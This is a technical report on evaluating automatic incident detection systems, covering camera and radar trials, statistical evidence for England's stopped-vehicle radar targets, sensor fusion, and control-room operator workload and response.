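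An older trial shows that checking software against an incident log can hide how many events the software misses. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute ran commercial software on 24 movable cameras for 12 weeks and reported the results in 2016. Of 974 stopped-vehicle alerts, 56 per cent were relevant, 24 per cent were false, and 20 per cent were of no operational interest. The proportion of bad alerts was therefore 24 or 44 per cent, depending on whether the last group is counted. The software did well against the regional incident log, detecting 34 incidents an average of seven minutes earlier, but it detected only 14 per cent of the events that people observed directly.

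That software is about ten years old, so the 14 per cent figure does not predict how a product on sale today would perform. The Florida trial does not provide a newer figure because it did not observe missed events in a comparable way.

England's motorways use radar to detect stopped vehicles, but the road authority has also tried camera software on 32 existing video feeds. Huisken and colleagues report an "accuracy" of 93.7 per cent for its stopped-vehicle alerts. The trial sorted alerts into true, false and those caused by faults in the video feed, so this figure does not account for vehicles the software missed. Nearly 58 per cent of the stopped vehicles were in refuge areas, 19 per cent were on ordinary hard shoulders and 14 per cent were maintenance vehicles. Single vehicles stopped in live lanes made up 3.7 per cent.

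To estimate a detection rate, reviewers have to look for events without knowing what the software reported. They can watch randomly chosen hours of video, with extra hours at night and in rain, and note when each vehicle stops and moves off. This is slow work on an open road with few breakdowns, where most of the events will be on the shoulder.

### Tunnels

Tunnel cameras usually stay fixed on one view, under artificial light, with no snow or low cloud in front of them. Results from a tunnel are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on an open motorway. They may not even apply throughout the tunnel, because conditions are different near the portals. PIARC lists sunlight near the portals, reflections, vehicle lights and the switching of the tunnel lighting among the factors a designer has to consider.

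Citilog's *Enhancing Automatic Incident Detection (AID) Efficiency with CT-ADL Technology on tunnels* (2024) describes a French tunnel with two 330-metre tubes and 24 cameras. Before an upgrade, the system raised one false alert per camera every three days, or eight a day for the whole tunnel. Light effects caused two-thirds of them and water on the road another 14 per cent. These figures need checking because they come from a vendor and describe equipment it was about to replace. They nevertheless suggest that a tunnel test should report the portal cameras separately and include bright mornings and wet days.

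A missed event can be more serious in a tunnel than on an open motorway. *A new guide on automatic incident detection through image analysis*, from the French government's tunnel centre (CETU), cites operating experience that video surveillance with automatic detection is the main way significant tunnel incidents are discovered. According to PIARC, a serious vehicle fire normally develops after traffic has stopped. A stopped-vehicle alert can therefore reach the operator before any heat or smoke detector responds, which gives more time to set the ventilation and close the tunnel.

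The Dutch tunnel standard is correspondingly strict. As Huisken and colleagues summarise it, the system must report, within 10 seconds, at least 99.9% of vehicles that stop or drive too slowly, and at least 99% of its reports must be valid. The standard prescribes inductive loops about 60 metres apart, so these figures do not show what cameras can achieve. The Flemish road authority, by contrast, said in the same survey that it no longer sets formal requirements because they had proved unfeasible. Instead, it adjusts and combines systems until the number of false alerts is workable. That is understandable, but if nobody also measures missed events, adjustments that reduce false alerts may make detection worse without anyone noticing.

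In a trial in England's 490-metre Southwick Hill road tunnel, four camera units with neural-network software detected 187 incidents, missed one and sent no false alerts. The trial ran from February to June 2019, after a period of training and tuning, with separate fixed cameras for checking. However, it allowed 120 seconds for each detection, 12 times the Dutch limit. Huisken and colleagues also give a single total for slow, stopped and wrong-way vehicles. If nearly all of the 187 were slow vehicles, the trial would provide little evidence of how well the system detects wrong-way driving.

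### Staged incidents and months of tuning

Testing is easier in a tunnel, which the operator can close at night to stage incidents. A crew can stop a car in each lane, walk along the carriageway or leave a box on the road. Testers can then measure the true detection rate and the time to detect without waiting months for real incidents.

Caltrans' *Automated Video Incident Detection Systems* (2012) summarises tests published in 2006 from the tunnels of the Attica toll road in Greece. Three suppliers connected their products to eight existing cameras and adjusted the settings themselves. In staged incidents, detection rates ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. The review attributes the poor performance to immature technology, software designed to do too many things, and cameras in unsuitable positions. The products are now out of date, but unsuitable camera positions remain a problem.

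Wrong-way driving is dangerous to miss but too rare to wait for, so staging it is almost the only practical way to test detection. NOCoE's *Next Generation Traffic Data and Incident Detection from Video* describes a controlled wrong-way test alongside ordinary checks of alerts in Iowa, Missouri and Ontario. Florida's transport department, FDOT, separately compared video wrong-way detectors. One product was very good at detecting the vehicles that passed, one was mediocre and one missed the great majority. An authority using the last product might have taken the lack of alerts to mean that nobody was driving the wrong way.

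Staged tests can make a system look better than it is in some respects. A closed tunnel has no lorries to hide the stopped car and no queue of headlights, and the crew may stop in the middle of the picture when a real driver would have coasted to the wall. Measuring false alerts takes weeks of live traffic in different seasons, so a few nights of staged tests are not enough. As at junctions, retuning requires further testing. If an engineer lengthens the stop timer to reduce false alerts, the crew has to repeat the staged events.

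The test programme should therefore include the several months of live tuning that PIARC describes. Bossu (2014), in *Optimising automatic incident detection (AID) based on image processing*, recommends first deciding which events to detect, then calibrating for the best compromise between missed events, false alerts and delay. CETU's *Détection Automatique d'Incidents par analyse d'images en tunnel* (2015) gives the same advice on calibration.

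PIARC's advice to limit the types of event matters because each type adds false alerts, and its list for tunnels has ten types, including stopped vehicles, smoke and lost loads. Suppose each type produces one false alert per camera every 50 days. With 24 cameras, all ten types would produce almost five false alerts a day, and three types about one and a half. But switching off a type means missing every event of that type, so the operator should choose which types to keep by the harm an undetected event could cause. Pedestrian detection, for example, might be worth keeping over slow-vehicle detection even if it produces more false alerts.

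### Combining independent sensors

When one sensor misses a vehicle, another may detect it. If two sensors with detection rates d₁ and d₂ miss vehicles independently, the combined detection rate is 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) when either sensor can alert the control room, and d₁ × d₂ when both must respond. For two sensors that each detect 80 per cent of vehicles, the combined rates are 96 per cent and 64 per cent respectively. The first figure would be too high if fog or a tall lorry affected both sensors at once.

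No such formula gives the combined false discovery rate. Cornwell points out that calculating that rate requires data on how often the sensors are wrong at the same time.

Cornwell's study for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR) applied these rules to alerts from two systems on the same European highway in 2020 and 2021. The systems used different technologies, which the study does not identify. System A had 564 true alerts and 23 false ones. System B's results had to come from operating logs and are less certain. There was no complete ground truth, so Cornwell assumed that every stopped vehicle had triggered an alert from at least one system.

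| Rule | Maximum detection rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| System A alone | 36% | 4% |
| System B alone | 82% | 31% |
| Either system responds | 100% | 27% |
| Both systems respond | 17% | 1% |

The "either" rule produces slightly more false alerts than System B, although it looks better in both columns. Its false discovery rate is lower only because it adds many true alerts from System A. The "both" rule almost eliminates false alerts but misses five vehicles in six.

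The 100 per cent is an assumption, as Cornwell makes clear by calling the detection rates maximums. The overlap between the systems allows another estimate, by a method biologists use to count animals. If the systems detect vehicles independently, the share of System B's vehicles that System A also found should be close to System A's detection rate for all vehicles. That share is 17 ÷ 82, or about 21 per cent. The same reasoning gives a detection rate of about 47 per cent for System B and about 58 per cent for the two together. These estimates would be too low if the study failed to pair up some alerts, and too high if the systems share weaknesses. Even so, it is quite possible that four in ten of the stopped vehicles triggered no alert from either system.

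Combining the alerts can also help an operator decide what to look at first. On Cornwell's figures, an alert from System B has a 70 per cent chance of being true when it arrives. This rises to 99 per cent if System A also responds and falls to 56 per cent if System A does not. Cornwell suggests using System A's response to change an alert's priority, but not to withhold the alert. This is sensible because more than half of the alerts that System A does not confirm are still real.

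The most useful second source fails for different reasons than a camera does. eCall, the emergency system in newer European cars, sends the vehicle's position when an airbag inflates or someone presses a button, whatever the visibility. Cornwell estimates, from limited data, that about 5 per cent of automatic activations and 40 per cent of manual ones are false. The data could reach a traffic control room in seconds, while a voice call passed between organisations commonly takes 14 or 21 minutes. But older cars don't have eCall, and drivers who break down may not press the button, so eCall can only supplement cameras.

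Adding a second program to the same camera brings much less independence. For example, a developer could use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to check each alert's clip and reject the alerts it classifies as false. This is in effect a "both" rule. The model can remove false alerts, but it never receives clips of vehicles that the detector missed, and it may reject a real alert because the picture is dark or blurred. When testing such a system, people should therefore review a sample of the rejected alerts, especially those from live lanes at night, as well as the alerts that reach the operator.

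## How much test evidence is enough: stopped vehicle detection in England

England's motorway system for detecting stopped vehicles uses radar, not cameras, so its results do not show how well a camera would perform. They are still the best public example of how to judge whether a detector that alerts a control room has been tested enough. Reviewers look for stopped vehicles on recorded video and then check whether the radar reported each one, so the results include missed vehicles, which the Florida camera trial could not count. The regulator has published four rounds of results, including a failure and a disputed change of method.

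The radar covers "all lane running" motorways, where the hard shoulder has become a permanent traffic lane and a driver in trouble has to reach an emergency area. When the system detects a stopped vehicle, it alerts the control room and automatically shows "report of obstruction" on signs upstream. An operator then checks the cameras and closes the lane if necessary. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, set three main targets. The radar should detect at least 80 per cent of stopped vehicles, take no more than 20 seconds on average to do so, and keep false alerts below 15 per cent of all alerts.

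### Four rounds of tests

Each test covers 24 hours of video from one scheme, a stretch of motorway converted as a single project. The trade magazine Highways reports that the video comes from 15 cameras per scheme. The first round covered 17 schemes, and the national figures missed all three targets by a wide margin. The Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) called for urgent action.

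National Highways finished upgrading the radar software in June 2023, partly to filter out repeated alerts from vehicles in queues. In *Independent evaluation of the effectiveness and operation of SVD and end-to-end systems*, the company's chief executive, Harris (2023), reported detection rates of 91 to 97 per cent at three pilot schemes. Harris added that the company had also changed its test method, and advised "significant caution" in comparing the results with earlier ones. In *Performance of stopped vehicle detection systems on smart motorways*, the regulator's chief executive, Larkinson (2023), welcomed the figures but noted that they came from only three sites.

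The Office of Rail and Road then published results for all the upgraded schemes in its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2023). Its *Annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2025) explains that roadworks limited the next round to 12 schemes. Its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) gives the latest results.

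| Radar results | Target | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes tested | – | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |
| Stopped-vehicle events | – | – | 564 | 476 | 926 |
| Detection rate | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| False discovery rate | Under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | At most 20 s | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Share of all events detected within 20 s | None | – | 82% | 78% | 75% |

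An event is one or more vehicles stopping together, other than in a queue. The last row is calculated from figures in the regulator's reports, which do not give it directly. The regulator reports that, of the vehicles the radar detected in 2025, it detected 88 per cent within 20 seconds. This measure leaves out every vehicle the radar missed, as Highways noted of the 2023 figures.

The radar has met all three national targets since the upgrade, but its detection rate has fallen each year. If the true rate had not changed, a difference as large as that between 2023 and 2025 would arise by chance only about one time in 50. The set of schemes tested also changed, so the rate may have fallen because the added roads are harder for the radar. Checking only whether the rate meets the 80 per cent target would not prompt anyone to investigate the cause.

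### What 786 out of 926 shows

In 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 events, or 84.9 per cent. Another day of testing would have given a slightly different figure even if the radar's true detection rate had been the same. If that rate is p and each test includes n events, the results of repeated tests have a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), and about 95 per cent of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of p.

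A 95 per cent confidence interval contains every value of the true rate, p, for which the actual result would fall within the range expected 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 82.4 per cent, the standard error with 926 events would be 1.25 percentage points, so results up to 84.9 per cent would be unsurprising. If the true rate were 87.0 per cent, results down to 84.8 per cent would be unsurprising. The interval is therefore about 82 to 87 per cent. This is entirely above the 80 per cent target, so the national figure is good evidence that the radar met its target on the events tested.

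The same method gives a very different result for a single scheme. On part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 events, or 76 per cent. Any true rate from 58 to 88 per cent could plausibly have produced that score. The scheme scored below the 80 per cent target, but the test cannot show whether its true rate is also below the target.

A perfect score can also be weak evidence. On the M6 between junctions 10a and 13, the radar detected all 22 events. A radar with a true detection rate of 85 per cent would have about a 3 per cent chance (0.85²²) of doing the same. A 95 per cent interval allows 2.5 per cent at each end, so it still includes a true rate of 85 per cent, and the scheme may be no better than the national average.

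The rule of three is a shortcut for tests without failures. If n trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ n. With a failure rate of q, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 22 events, the rule gives a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and so a detection rate of at least 86 per cent. This is slightly higher than 85 per cent because the rule puts the whole 5 per cent at one end of the range.

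Under the rule, high targets take many tests to prove. A tester who stages incidents needs about 300 detections without a miss to support a detection rate of 99 per cent, and about 3,000 to support the 99.9 per cent in the Dutch tunnel standard.

All these calculations assume that one miss does not make another more likely. But a faulty radar can miss several vehicles on the same day, and all the events in a 24-hour test share the same weather. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the intervals show, particularly for a single scheme.

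### How many events to plan for

A tester should choose the number of events before the test, since the number needed depends on how far the true rate is likely to exceed the target. Suppose the authority wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing a system whose true rate is 80 per cent. The pass mark then has to be 1.645 standard errors above 80 per cent, which is 0.80 + 0.658 ÷ √n for n events.

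A system with a true rate of 85 per cent should also have a good chance of passing, say 80 per cent. In four-fifths of tests, such a system will score above 0.85 − 0.301 ÷ √n, which is 0.842 standard errors below 85 per cent. The test is large enough when that score equals the pass mark, which makes √n equal to 0.959 ÷ 0.05, or 19.2, and n about 370. The pass mark is then about 83.4 per cent, so a score of 81 per cent in a test of this size would not show that the target had been met.

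The 2025 tests found an average of 37 events per scheme in 24 hours, which gives a rough idea of how much video each case needs.

| True detection rate | Events needed to show it exceeds 80% | Days of video at an average scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2,400 | 65 |
| 85% | 370 | 10 |
| 90% | 83 | Just over 2 |

A day of video is therefore too little for almost any scheme, and even less adequate for vehicles stopped in live lanes, which matter most. These made up 112 of the 564 events in 2023, or about five per scheme. When the Office of Rail and Road asked for evidence on them, National Highways replied that the detection rate was 89 per cent both in live lanes and in emergency areas. For 112 events, that gives an interval of about 82 to 94 per cent, which is reassuring for the country as a whole. Showing the same for one scheme with a true rate of 85 per cent would take more than two months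 of video.

### A national average and a weak site

Nobody had set a required sample size before the 2023 tests, according to Highways magazine. The magazine obtained the results for individual schemes, and 5 of the 21 had detection rates below 80 per cent. The scheme with the lowest rate detected 10 of 15 events. The regulator's report had given only regional and national figures. The regulator told the magazine that it combined the results because the samples for single schemes were small.

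Small samples are a good reason not to condemn a scheme, but they are not a reason to accept it. A national average is very weak evidence of how any one site performs. If 24 schemes each detected 88 per cent of vehicles and the 25th detected none, the average would still be over 84 per cent.

According to the test document that Highways magazine obtained, the tests were meant to confirm each scheme's performance. If a scheme failed, National Highways' own procedure was to find the cause, fix it and test again. Instead, the company used the combined results to move all 21 schemes into routine service. It told the magazine that it made sense to keep using the technology during the improvements because the technology was still making the road safer. That is a good reason to leave the radar on, but it doesn't show that a particular scheme has met its target.

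The Office of Rail and Road has since published figures for each scheme. In 2025, 13 of the 75 results missed their targets: six for detection, two for false alerts and five for time. The regulator said these results were close to the targets and did not suggest an underlying problem with the system.

Chance could explain much of the pattern in the detection results. If every scheme had a true detection rate of 85 per cent and was tested on 37 events, each would have about an 18 per cent chance of scoring below 80 per cent, so four or five of the 25 would be expected to do so by chance. The passes are uncertain too, because a scheme that detects only 75 per cent of vehicles would pass such a test about one time in four.

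Repeated results can help separate bad luck from a weak site. The M1 scheme that detected 22 of 29 events in 2025 had detected 18 of 26 the year before, a combined 40 of 55, or 73 per cent. A scheme with a true rate of 85 per cent would do that badly only about one time in 75. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the scheme was singled out for its poor results, but it also missed the target in 2023. National Highways attributed the 2023 and 2024 results to separate equipment faults, since repaired. But faults affect drivers too, so a site that keeps having them on test days deserves more testing.

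Averages can also hide slow detections within a scheme. On the M1 between junctions 32 and 35a, the radar detected 13 events, 10 of them within 20 seconds, but the average detection time was 47.5 seconds. The other three must have averaged well over two minutes.

A more workable rule would combine a national target with a lower minimum for each site. If a scheme's true rate is 85 per cent, it takes only about 50 events to show that the rate exceeds 70 per cent, and most schemes could supply that many in two days. Each scheme would stay under test, with other protection in place, until it had shown this. The authority would have to fix the number of events in advance, because a weak scheme allowed to keep repeating a short test will eventually pass by chance.

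### The alerts left out

When National Highways changed its test method in 2023, it stopped counting alerts from outside the area the radar is meant to cover. It also excluded "unverified" alerts, where the video did not show everything the test had to measure. In a typical case, the camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped, so nobody can tell how long the radar took to detect it.

The Office of Rail and Road reported that this removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85 per cent, leaving 564. But 564 is the number of events, including 62 that the radar missed, so they cannot all be alerts. According to Highways, the regulator's next safety report corrected the mistake. That report gives the unverified share as 67 per cent for five of the schemes tested in 2023, and 62 per cent for the 12 tested in 2024. The 85 per cent figure is probably too high, but the test still set aside most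 of the alerts.

According to the regulator, the company wanted to use only data it was certain about. If an operator turns a camera towards an alert and sees a stopped car, the alert was almost certainly correct. But if the camera shows an empty lane, the alert may have been false or the car may have driven off. More than half of the verified stops on the M20 lasted less than 135 seconds. Counting the first case as a success and ignoring the second would overstate the radar's accuracy, so the company excluded both.

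This is a good argument when measuring the detection rate. Operators turn cameras towards vehicles that the radar has detected, but they get no such prompt when it misses one. Including the vehicles they find this way would add many detections and hardly any misses.

The Office of Rail and Road later asked for a check on the excluded data. Of the unverified events that the company could assess, the radar had detected 78 of 84 in 2023 and 69 of 73 in 2024. This gave the regulator more confidence that the main results were representative. But the result needs the same caution, because a high detection rate was almost guaranteed if cameras recorded many of these vehicles only because an alert had prompted an operator to look.

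Excluding unverified alerts could have a larger effect on the false discovery rate. In 2024, 49 of the verified alerts were false. The company matched 378 of the 1,352 unverified alerts to a stopped vehicle, which leaves 974 unexplained. The rate for all 2,180 alerts could therefore range from about 2 per cent, if none of the unexplained alerts were false, to 47 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. The radar would miss its 15 per cent target if about 29 per cent of the unexplained alerts were false, and the published figures cannot rule that out.

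The false discovery rate also depends on what the tester counts, because one stopped vehicle can trigger several alerts. In 2023, the 502 detected events produced 1,221 alerts, and there were another 78 false alerts. The published rate of 6 per cent is 78 out of the total of 1,299. If each detected event is counted once, and the false alerts were all separate, the rate is 78 out of 580, or 13 per cent. This is probably closer to what operators see, because the system shows them only one alert for each location.

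The change of method also makes it hard to say how much the software upgrade helped. The 2022 detection rate was a worst case that counted unverifiable events as missed detections. Suppose 100 vehicles stop, the video is good enough to check 60, and the radar detects 51 of those. The worst-case rate is 51 per cent, and the rate after excluding the 40 unverifiable events is 85 per cent, with no change to the radar.

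National Highways answered this objection by applying both methods to data from before and after the upgrade at the three pilot schemes. The regulator reported that all three measures improved under both methods, and its staff saw far fewer false alerts when they revisited a control room. The upgrade therefore very probably worked. However, Highways pointed out that the regulator's report did not include the comparison, so the public does not know how much detection improved.

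An independent review in 2024 judged the company's test method "capable and statistically meaningful". It also suggested longer tests at schemes where few vehicles stop. An authority testing a camera system can also publish the number of cases it excluded, with the best and worst results possible had those cases been counted. If the worst result still meets the target, the exclusions do not change whether the system passes.

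### What an 80 per cent target means for safety

The radar exists because an analysis between 2010 and 2012 found that removing the hard shoulder would increase the risk from vehicles stopped in live lanes when traffic was light. At busy times a queue soon forms behind a stopped vehicle, and other detectors on the road respond to the queue. When traffic is light there may be no queue, so vehicles that the radar misses have less protection.

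National Highways told the regulator that the targets were based partly on what the technology could achieve at the time. They also involved trade-offs, since a higher detection rate would have meant slower detection. The 80 per cent target therefore did not come from deciding how much risk to accept and then working out the performance needed.

The company later estimated the effect on risk, calculating in 2022 that radar meeting the targets would reduce the overall risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8 per cent. The Office of Rail and Road objected that the company had not explored whether other targets, such as 90 per cent detection, would reduce the risk further. The company said it had considered this during its trials but supplied no evidence. When it used actual test results instead of the targets, it estimated reductions of 60.5 per cent for 2023 and 57.8 per cent for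 2024.

These estimates compare the road with and without radar. They do not show that it is as safe as a motorway with a hard shoulder, and National Highways found a higher risk of collisions with stopped vehicles in live lanes where there was no hard shoulder. An authority that removes a hard shoulder and adds a detector also needs to compare the road with a motorway that has a hard shoulder.

The target also applies only to the parts of the road that the radar covers, which must be at least 95 per cent of the total. If the radar only just meets both requirements, it detects 76 per cent of stopped vehicles, before allowing for time out of service. A safety case has to include what protects the other 24 per cent and how long each of those vehicles is likely to go unnoticed.

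### Using cameras to test the radar

The regulator has recommended larger samples and more frequent tests, but people cannot watch ten days of video from every scheme each year. National Highways has been trying out software that finds stopped vehicles in the recordings. It reported promising results in 2023 and ran successful trials on video from the M6. In 2025 it was still investigating how to use the software to extend tests beyond 24 hours, according to the Office of Rail and Road.

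The software would then supply the ground truth for the radar, so the software's errors would affect the result. Suppose 400 vehicles stop and the radar detects 340, or 85 per cent. The video software finds 360 of the vehicles and also reports 40 that are not there. If the two systems' misses are unrelated, the radar will have detected 306 of the 360 real vehicles and none of the 40 false ones. The radar therefore appears to detect 306 of the 400 reported, or 76.5 per cent, and fails a test it should have passed.

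To avoid this, people need to check the disagreements on video, as they did at Rantoul, and also check a random sample of periods when neither system reported anything.

Longer recordings will not help when cameras point the wrong way. If two-thirds of the alerts are unverified on the first day, about two-thirds will probably be unverified on the tenth. *National Highways bins smart motorway camera upgrade* (Ames, 2026) reported in October that National Highways plans to spend £46 million replacing existing cameras on these motorways but has no plans to upgrade them. A cheaper improvement would be to keep some cameras on a fixed view during each test, including views of live lanes far from an emergency area, and let operators use the others.

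## What control-room operators can be relied on to do

The English tests measure the radar's performance only until it sends an alert, when the people in the stopped vehicle are still hardly safer than before. An operator has to notice the alert, find the vehicle on a camera, close the lane and send help, and a delay at any of these steps can lose the time that fast detection saved.

### How long each step takes

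The most detailed timings come from two trials of the radar in 2015 and early 2016, on about 3 km of the M62 and then on 13 km of the M25. *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (Tyler, Simpson and Hoose, 2016) describes what operators did when an alert appeared. They opened a list that gave the vehicle's position and the best camera to use, marked the alert as under investigation, and searched the road with the camera. If they found a vehicle, they told their colleagues, set the signs and signals, and then classified the alert on the screen.

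| Step | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Radar waits to be sure the vehicle has stopped | 12 seconds | Setting used in both trials |
| Alert reaches the operator's screen | Under 1 second | M25 trial |
| Operator investigates | 11 seconds on average, three-quarters within 30 seconds | Alerts that operators investigated, M25 |
| Operator classifies the alert | 50 seconds on average after it appears, 90 per cent within 2 minutes | Alerts that operators classified, M25 |
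| Operator sets signs and signals | Within 3 minutes of confirmation | A target, not a measurement |
| Traffic officer arrives | 9 minutes 49 seconds on average | September 2022, motorways with emergency areas over a mile apart |

Tyler and colleagues report an average of 11 seconds for everything up to setting the signs. That seems too short and probably covers only the time until the operator began to investigate. The averages for operators also exclude alerts that nobody dealt with, just as average detection times exclude missed vehicles.

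The arrival time comes from the Office of Rail and Road, which also reported on operators' speed in 2022. Operators were meant to classify 95 per cent of alerts within 90 seconds, but from April to August they classified fewer than 70 per cent in that time. The regulator considered this shortfall less critical than the radar's own failings because it did not directly affect safety. That is reasonable if operators close the lane before classifying the alert, as they did in the trials. But the same report also describes operators classifying an alert before setting the signals, in which case slow classification would delay the closure. An authority can avoid this ambiguity by measuring how long operators take to close the lane.

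A rough calculation shows how much the steps after detection matter. Suppose 100 vehicles stop in live lanes, the detector reports 85 of them, a working camera is available for 96 per cent of those, and operators deal with 70 per cent of the vehicles they can see, each within 90 seconds. Then 57 of the 100 vehicles get a prompt response. Improving the detector so that it reports 95 vehicles would raise this to 64, while getting operators to their 95 per cent target would raise it to 78. The assumed rates are close to English results from different years, but the 70 per cent covers every kind of alert, and operators may well be quicker with those from live lanes.

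### How many alerts reach the operators

If a control room has 500 cameras and each gives one false alert every three days, it gets about 167 false alerts a day, or roughly one every nine minutes, in addition to any alerts for real events. The per-camera rate is illustrative, but the French tunnel described earlier had the same rate before its upgrade.

At 50 seconds each, the day's false alerts take up about 2 hours 20 minutes of staff time, but they tend to arrive together because the same weather or light affects many cameras. If half of them come during two hours of low sun, one arrives every 86 seconds on average. Even if they arrive at random within those two hours, about 44 per cent will come within 50 seconds of the previous one, before an operator working alone has finished dealing with it.

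The English radar had a worse version of this problem. National Highways told the regulator that the radar could generate hundreds of alerts in short bursts, which it called "mirroring", and overwhelm operators. A daily average would hide such a burst, so a trial should also record the number of alerts in the busiest ten minutes.

Correct alerts also add to operators' workload, and many of them need no action. On the M25, only 9 per cent of the 2,925 alerts that Tyler and colleagues could check were false. But 1,596 were for vehicles in emergency areas, where operators did not have to respond, 456 were repeats, and 238 were for vehicles on the slip roads of a service area. Only 284, about one in ten or five a day, were for new obstructions in live lanes. An authority that looked only at the false discovery rate would greatly overestimate how many alerts were useful to operators.

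Operators' workload grew as the radar spread to more roads. In 2023, the Office of Rail and Road checked the automatic warning signs using records from two control rooms over two 24-hour periods. The records contained 1,719 alerts, which is at least 430 a day per room, or about one every three minutes, though some were probably repeats.

### Why many alerts went unanswered

In the M25 trial, up to three operators shared the job of responding to alerts and had other work to do. While the alerts were silent, operators investigated 19.7 per cent of them before the system cleared them. After the control room added a sound in late December 2015, the share rose to 53.4 per cent. On the M62, where one person on each shift was responsible for the alerts, the share was 87 per cent with silent alerts.

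Tyler and colleagues attribute the difference to the operators' other tasks and to the longer stretch of road, which produced about three times as many alerts a day. The two control rooms also used different traffic management software, so the trials cannot show which cause mattered most. Still, an alert that any of three busy operators could answer might plausibly wait longer than one assigned to a particular operator.

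The system cleared an alert one minute after the vehicle appeared to have left, so many of the unanswered alerts were for drivers who had stopped only briefly. The 53.4 per cent therefore does not mean that operators ignored nearly half of all broken-down vehicles.

However, some of the vehicles had not left. In a sample of 1,492 events, operators classified 539 before the radar cleared the alert. Among the other 953, video showed that 126 stops, or 13 per cent, lasted over two minutes longer than the system had recorded, and 37 lasted over ten minutes longer. Passing traffic may have made the radar lose the vehicle, or the software may have begun treating it as part of the stored background. Tyler and colleagues therefore recommend that operators review every alert, including those the system has already cleared.

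The evaluation concluded that operators also underestimated the radar. They estimated that it detected 40 to 70 per cent of stopped vehicles, while the official result was 86 per cent. Tyler and colleagues suggest that operators who turned a camera too late saw an empty road and assumed the detection was false.

The operators may have been closer to the truth than this implies. Reviewers found 294 stopped vehicles on night-time video, and the system had sent alerts for only 192 (65 per cent). The official figure counts another 62 as successes because, for example, the vehicle was out of range or the system was set to withhold alerts nearby. Excluding those 62 gives 83 per cent, a fair measure of the radar. But an operator who learned of one of these vehicles from a phone call would know only that the system had sent no alert.

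To reduce the load, Tyler and colleagues propose removing alerts for emergency areas, service areas and slip roads, and waiting 30 seconds instead of 12 before sending the rest. Together these changes would have cut the number of alerts on the M25 from 59 a day to 25. The longer wait doesn't seem worthwhile, because it accounts for only two or three of the alerts removed each day and leaves everyone who stops in a live lane unprotected for another 18 seconds.

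Removing emergency areas could also hide some live-lane incidents. By 2022 the English system instead labelled live-lane and emergency-area alerts differently, so operators could deal with the urgent ones first and still keep the others.

The remaining recommendations are a dedicated operator, cameras that turn to the right place automatically, written procedures, and an alert sound that operators can tell apart from others in the room. A dedicated operator is the quickest to arrange, but one person still cannot check several alerts at once.

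Operators can also switch alerts off, and may forget to switch them on again. During roadworks on the M62, they suppressed alerts for whole stretches, including lanes still open to traffic, and sometimes left them suppressed after the work had finished. The M25 software gave regular reminders, which operators found helpful. But it automatically withheld alerts in queues without notifying them, so they could believe that detection was working when it was not.

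### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully after many alerts that do not matter. If the 500 cameras in the example produce 167 false alerts and ten real ones a day, an operator finds something on only about one check in 18. A quick look at a dark picture will usually be enough to reach the right answer, so the risk in this habit is hard to see until an operator misses a vehicle.

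In 2022, when about three-quarters of the radar's alerts were false, the regulator warned that this could reduce operators' confidence and lead them to miss real alerts. The warning was sensible, but the response figures cannot confirm it because they don't show whether an operator left an alert unanswered after losing confidence in the system or while busy with something else, such as a call to the police. Separating these causes would require comparing operators' responses after runs of false alerts with their responses after runs of real ones, at equally busy times.

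Speed targets do not help, because an operator can meet them by rejecting alerts without looking properly. A supervisor can check for this by reviewing a random sample of rejected alerts against the recorded video. If 3 of 100 sampled alerts are real, and operators reject 160 alerts a day, they are dismissing about five real events a day.

Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people rely on a system's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. For example, an operator might accept an alert and close a lane without finding the vehicle. Operators can also wrongly assume the road is clear because there is no alert.

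In *Improving responses to stopped vehicle incidents*, Sharpe, Cornwell and colleagues (2022) asked road authorities in England, Scotland, Ireland and the Netherlands what they would do if traffic had slowed and a Waze user had reported an accident, but the radar covering that road had sent no alert. One authority would check its cameras, another would send someone out, and a third would only keep monitoring. The third authority's response may reflect distrust of Waze more than trust in the radar, because authorities were also reluctant to act on a single Waze report where there was no radar.

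How much a missing alert should lower an operator's confidence in a report depends on the detector's detection rate. Suppose a report of a stopped vehicle has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and the detector finds 85 per cent of stopped vehicles. Without an alert, the chance that a vehicle is there falls to 18 per cent, which is still too high to ignore. If fog has cut the detection rate to 40 per cent, the chance falls only to 47 per cent. Operators therefore need to know when detection is likely to be poor, and their procedures should require them to check a credible report whether or not the detector has responded.

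### Whether an operator makes detector errors harmless

An operator who checks every alert before anything happens can largely prevent harm from false alerts, given enough time and a clear picture. These checks do not catch vehicles the detector misses, because a missed vehicle raises no alert, so they only partly justify accepting a mediocre detector.

An operator's check of an alert is less reliable than it seems when it uses the camera that produced the alert, because fog, glare or a dirty lens can cause the software to make an error and also prevent the operator from seeing what is there. Turning a steerable camera to check an alert also interrupts detection.

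The English system avoids part of this problem because radar detects the vehicle and a camera confirms it. Operators told Tyler and colleagues that the radar would be useful in fog, when they might not see a vehicle on camera, but they would then be unable to confirm or reject the alert. They should classify such an alert as "could not see", separately from "false", and then check another camera or send a patrol. English operators already use neighbouring cameras when the nearest one is out of order. On a visit in 2023, the regulator's staff saw them turn cameras towards stopped vehicles within a few seconds, although operators at another control room had complained a year earlier that new camera controls were slow to respond.

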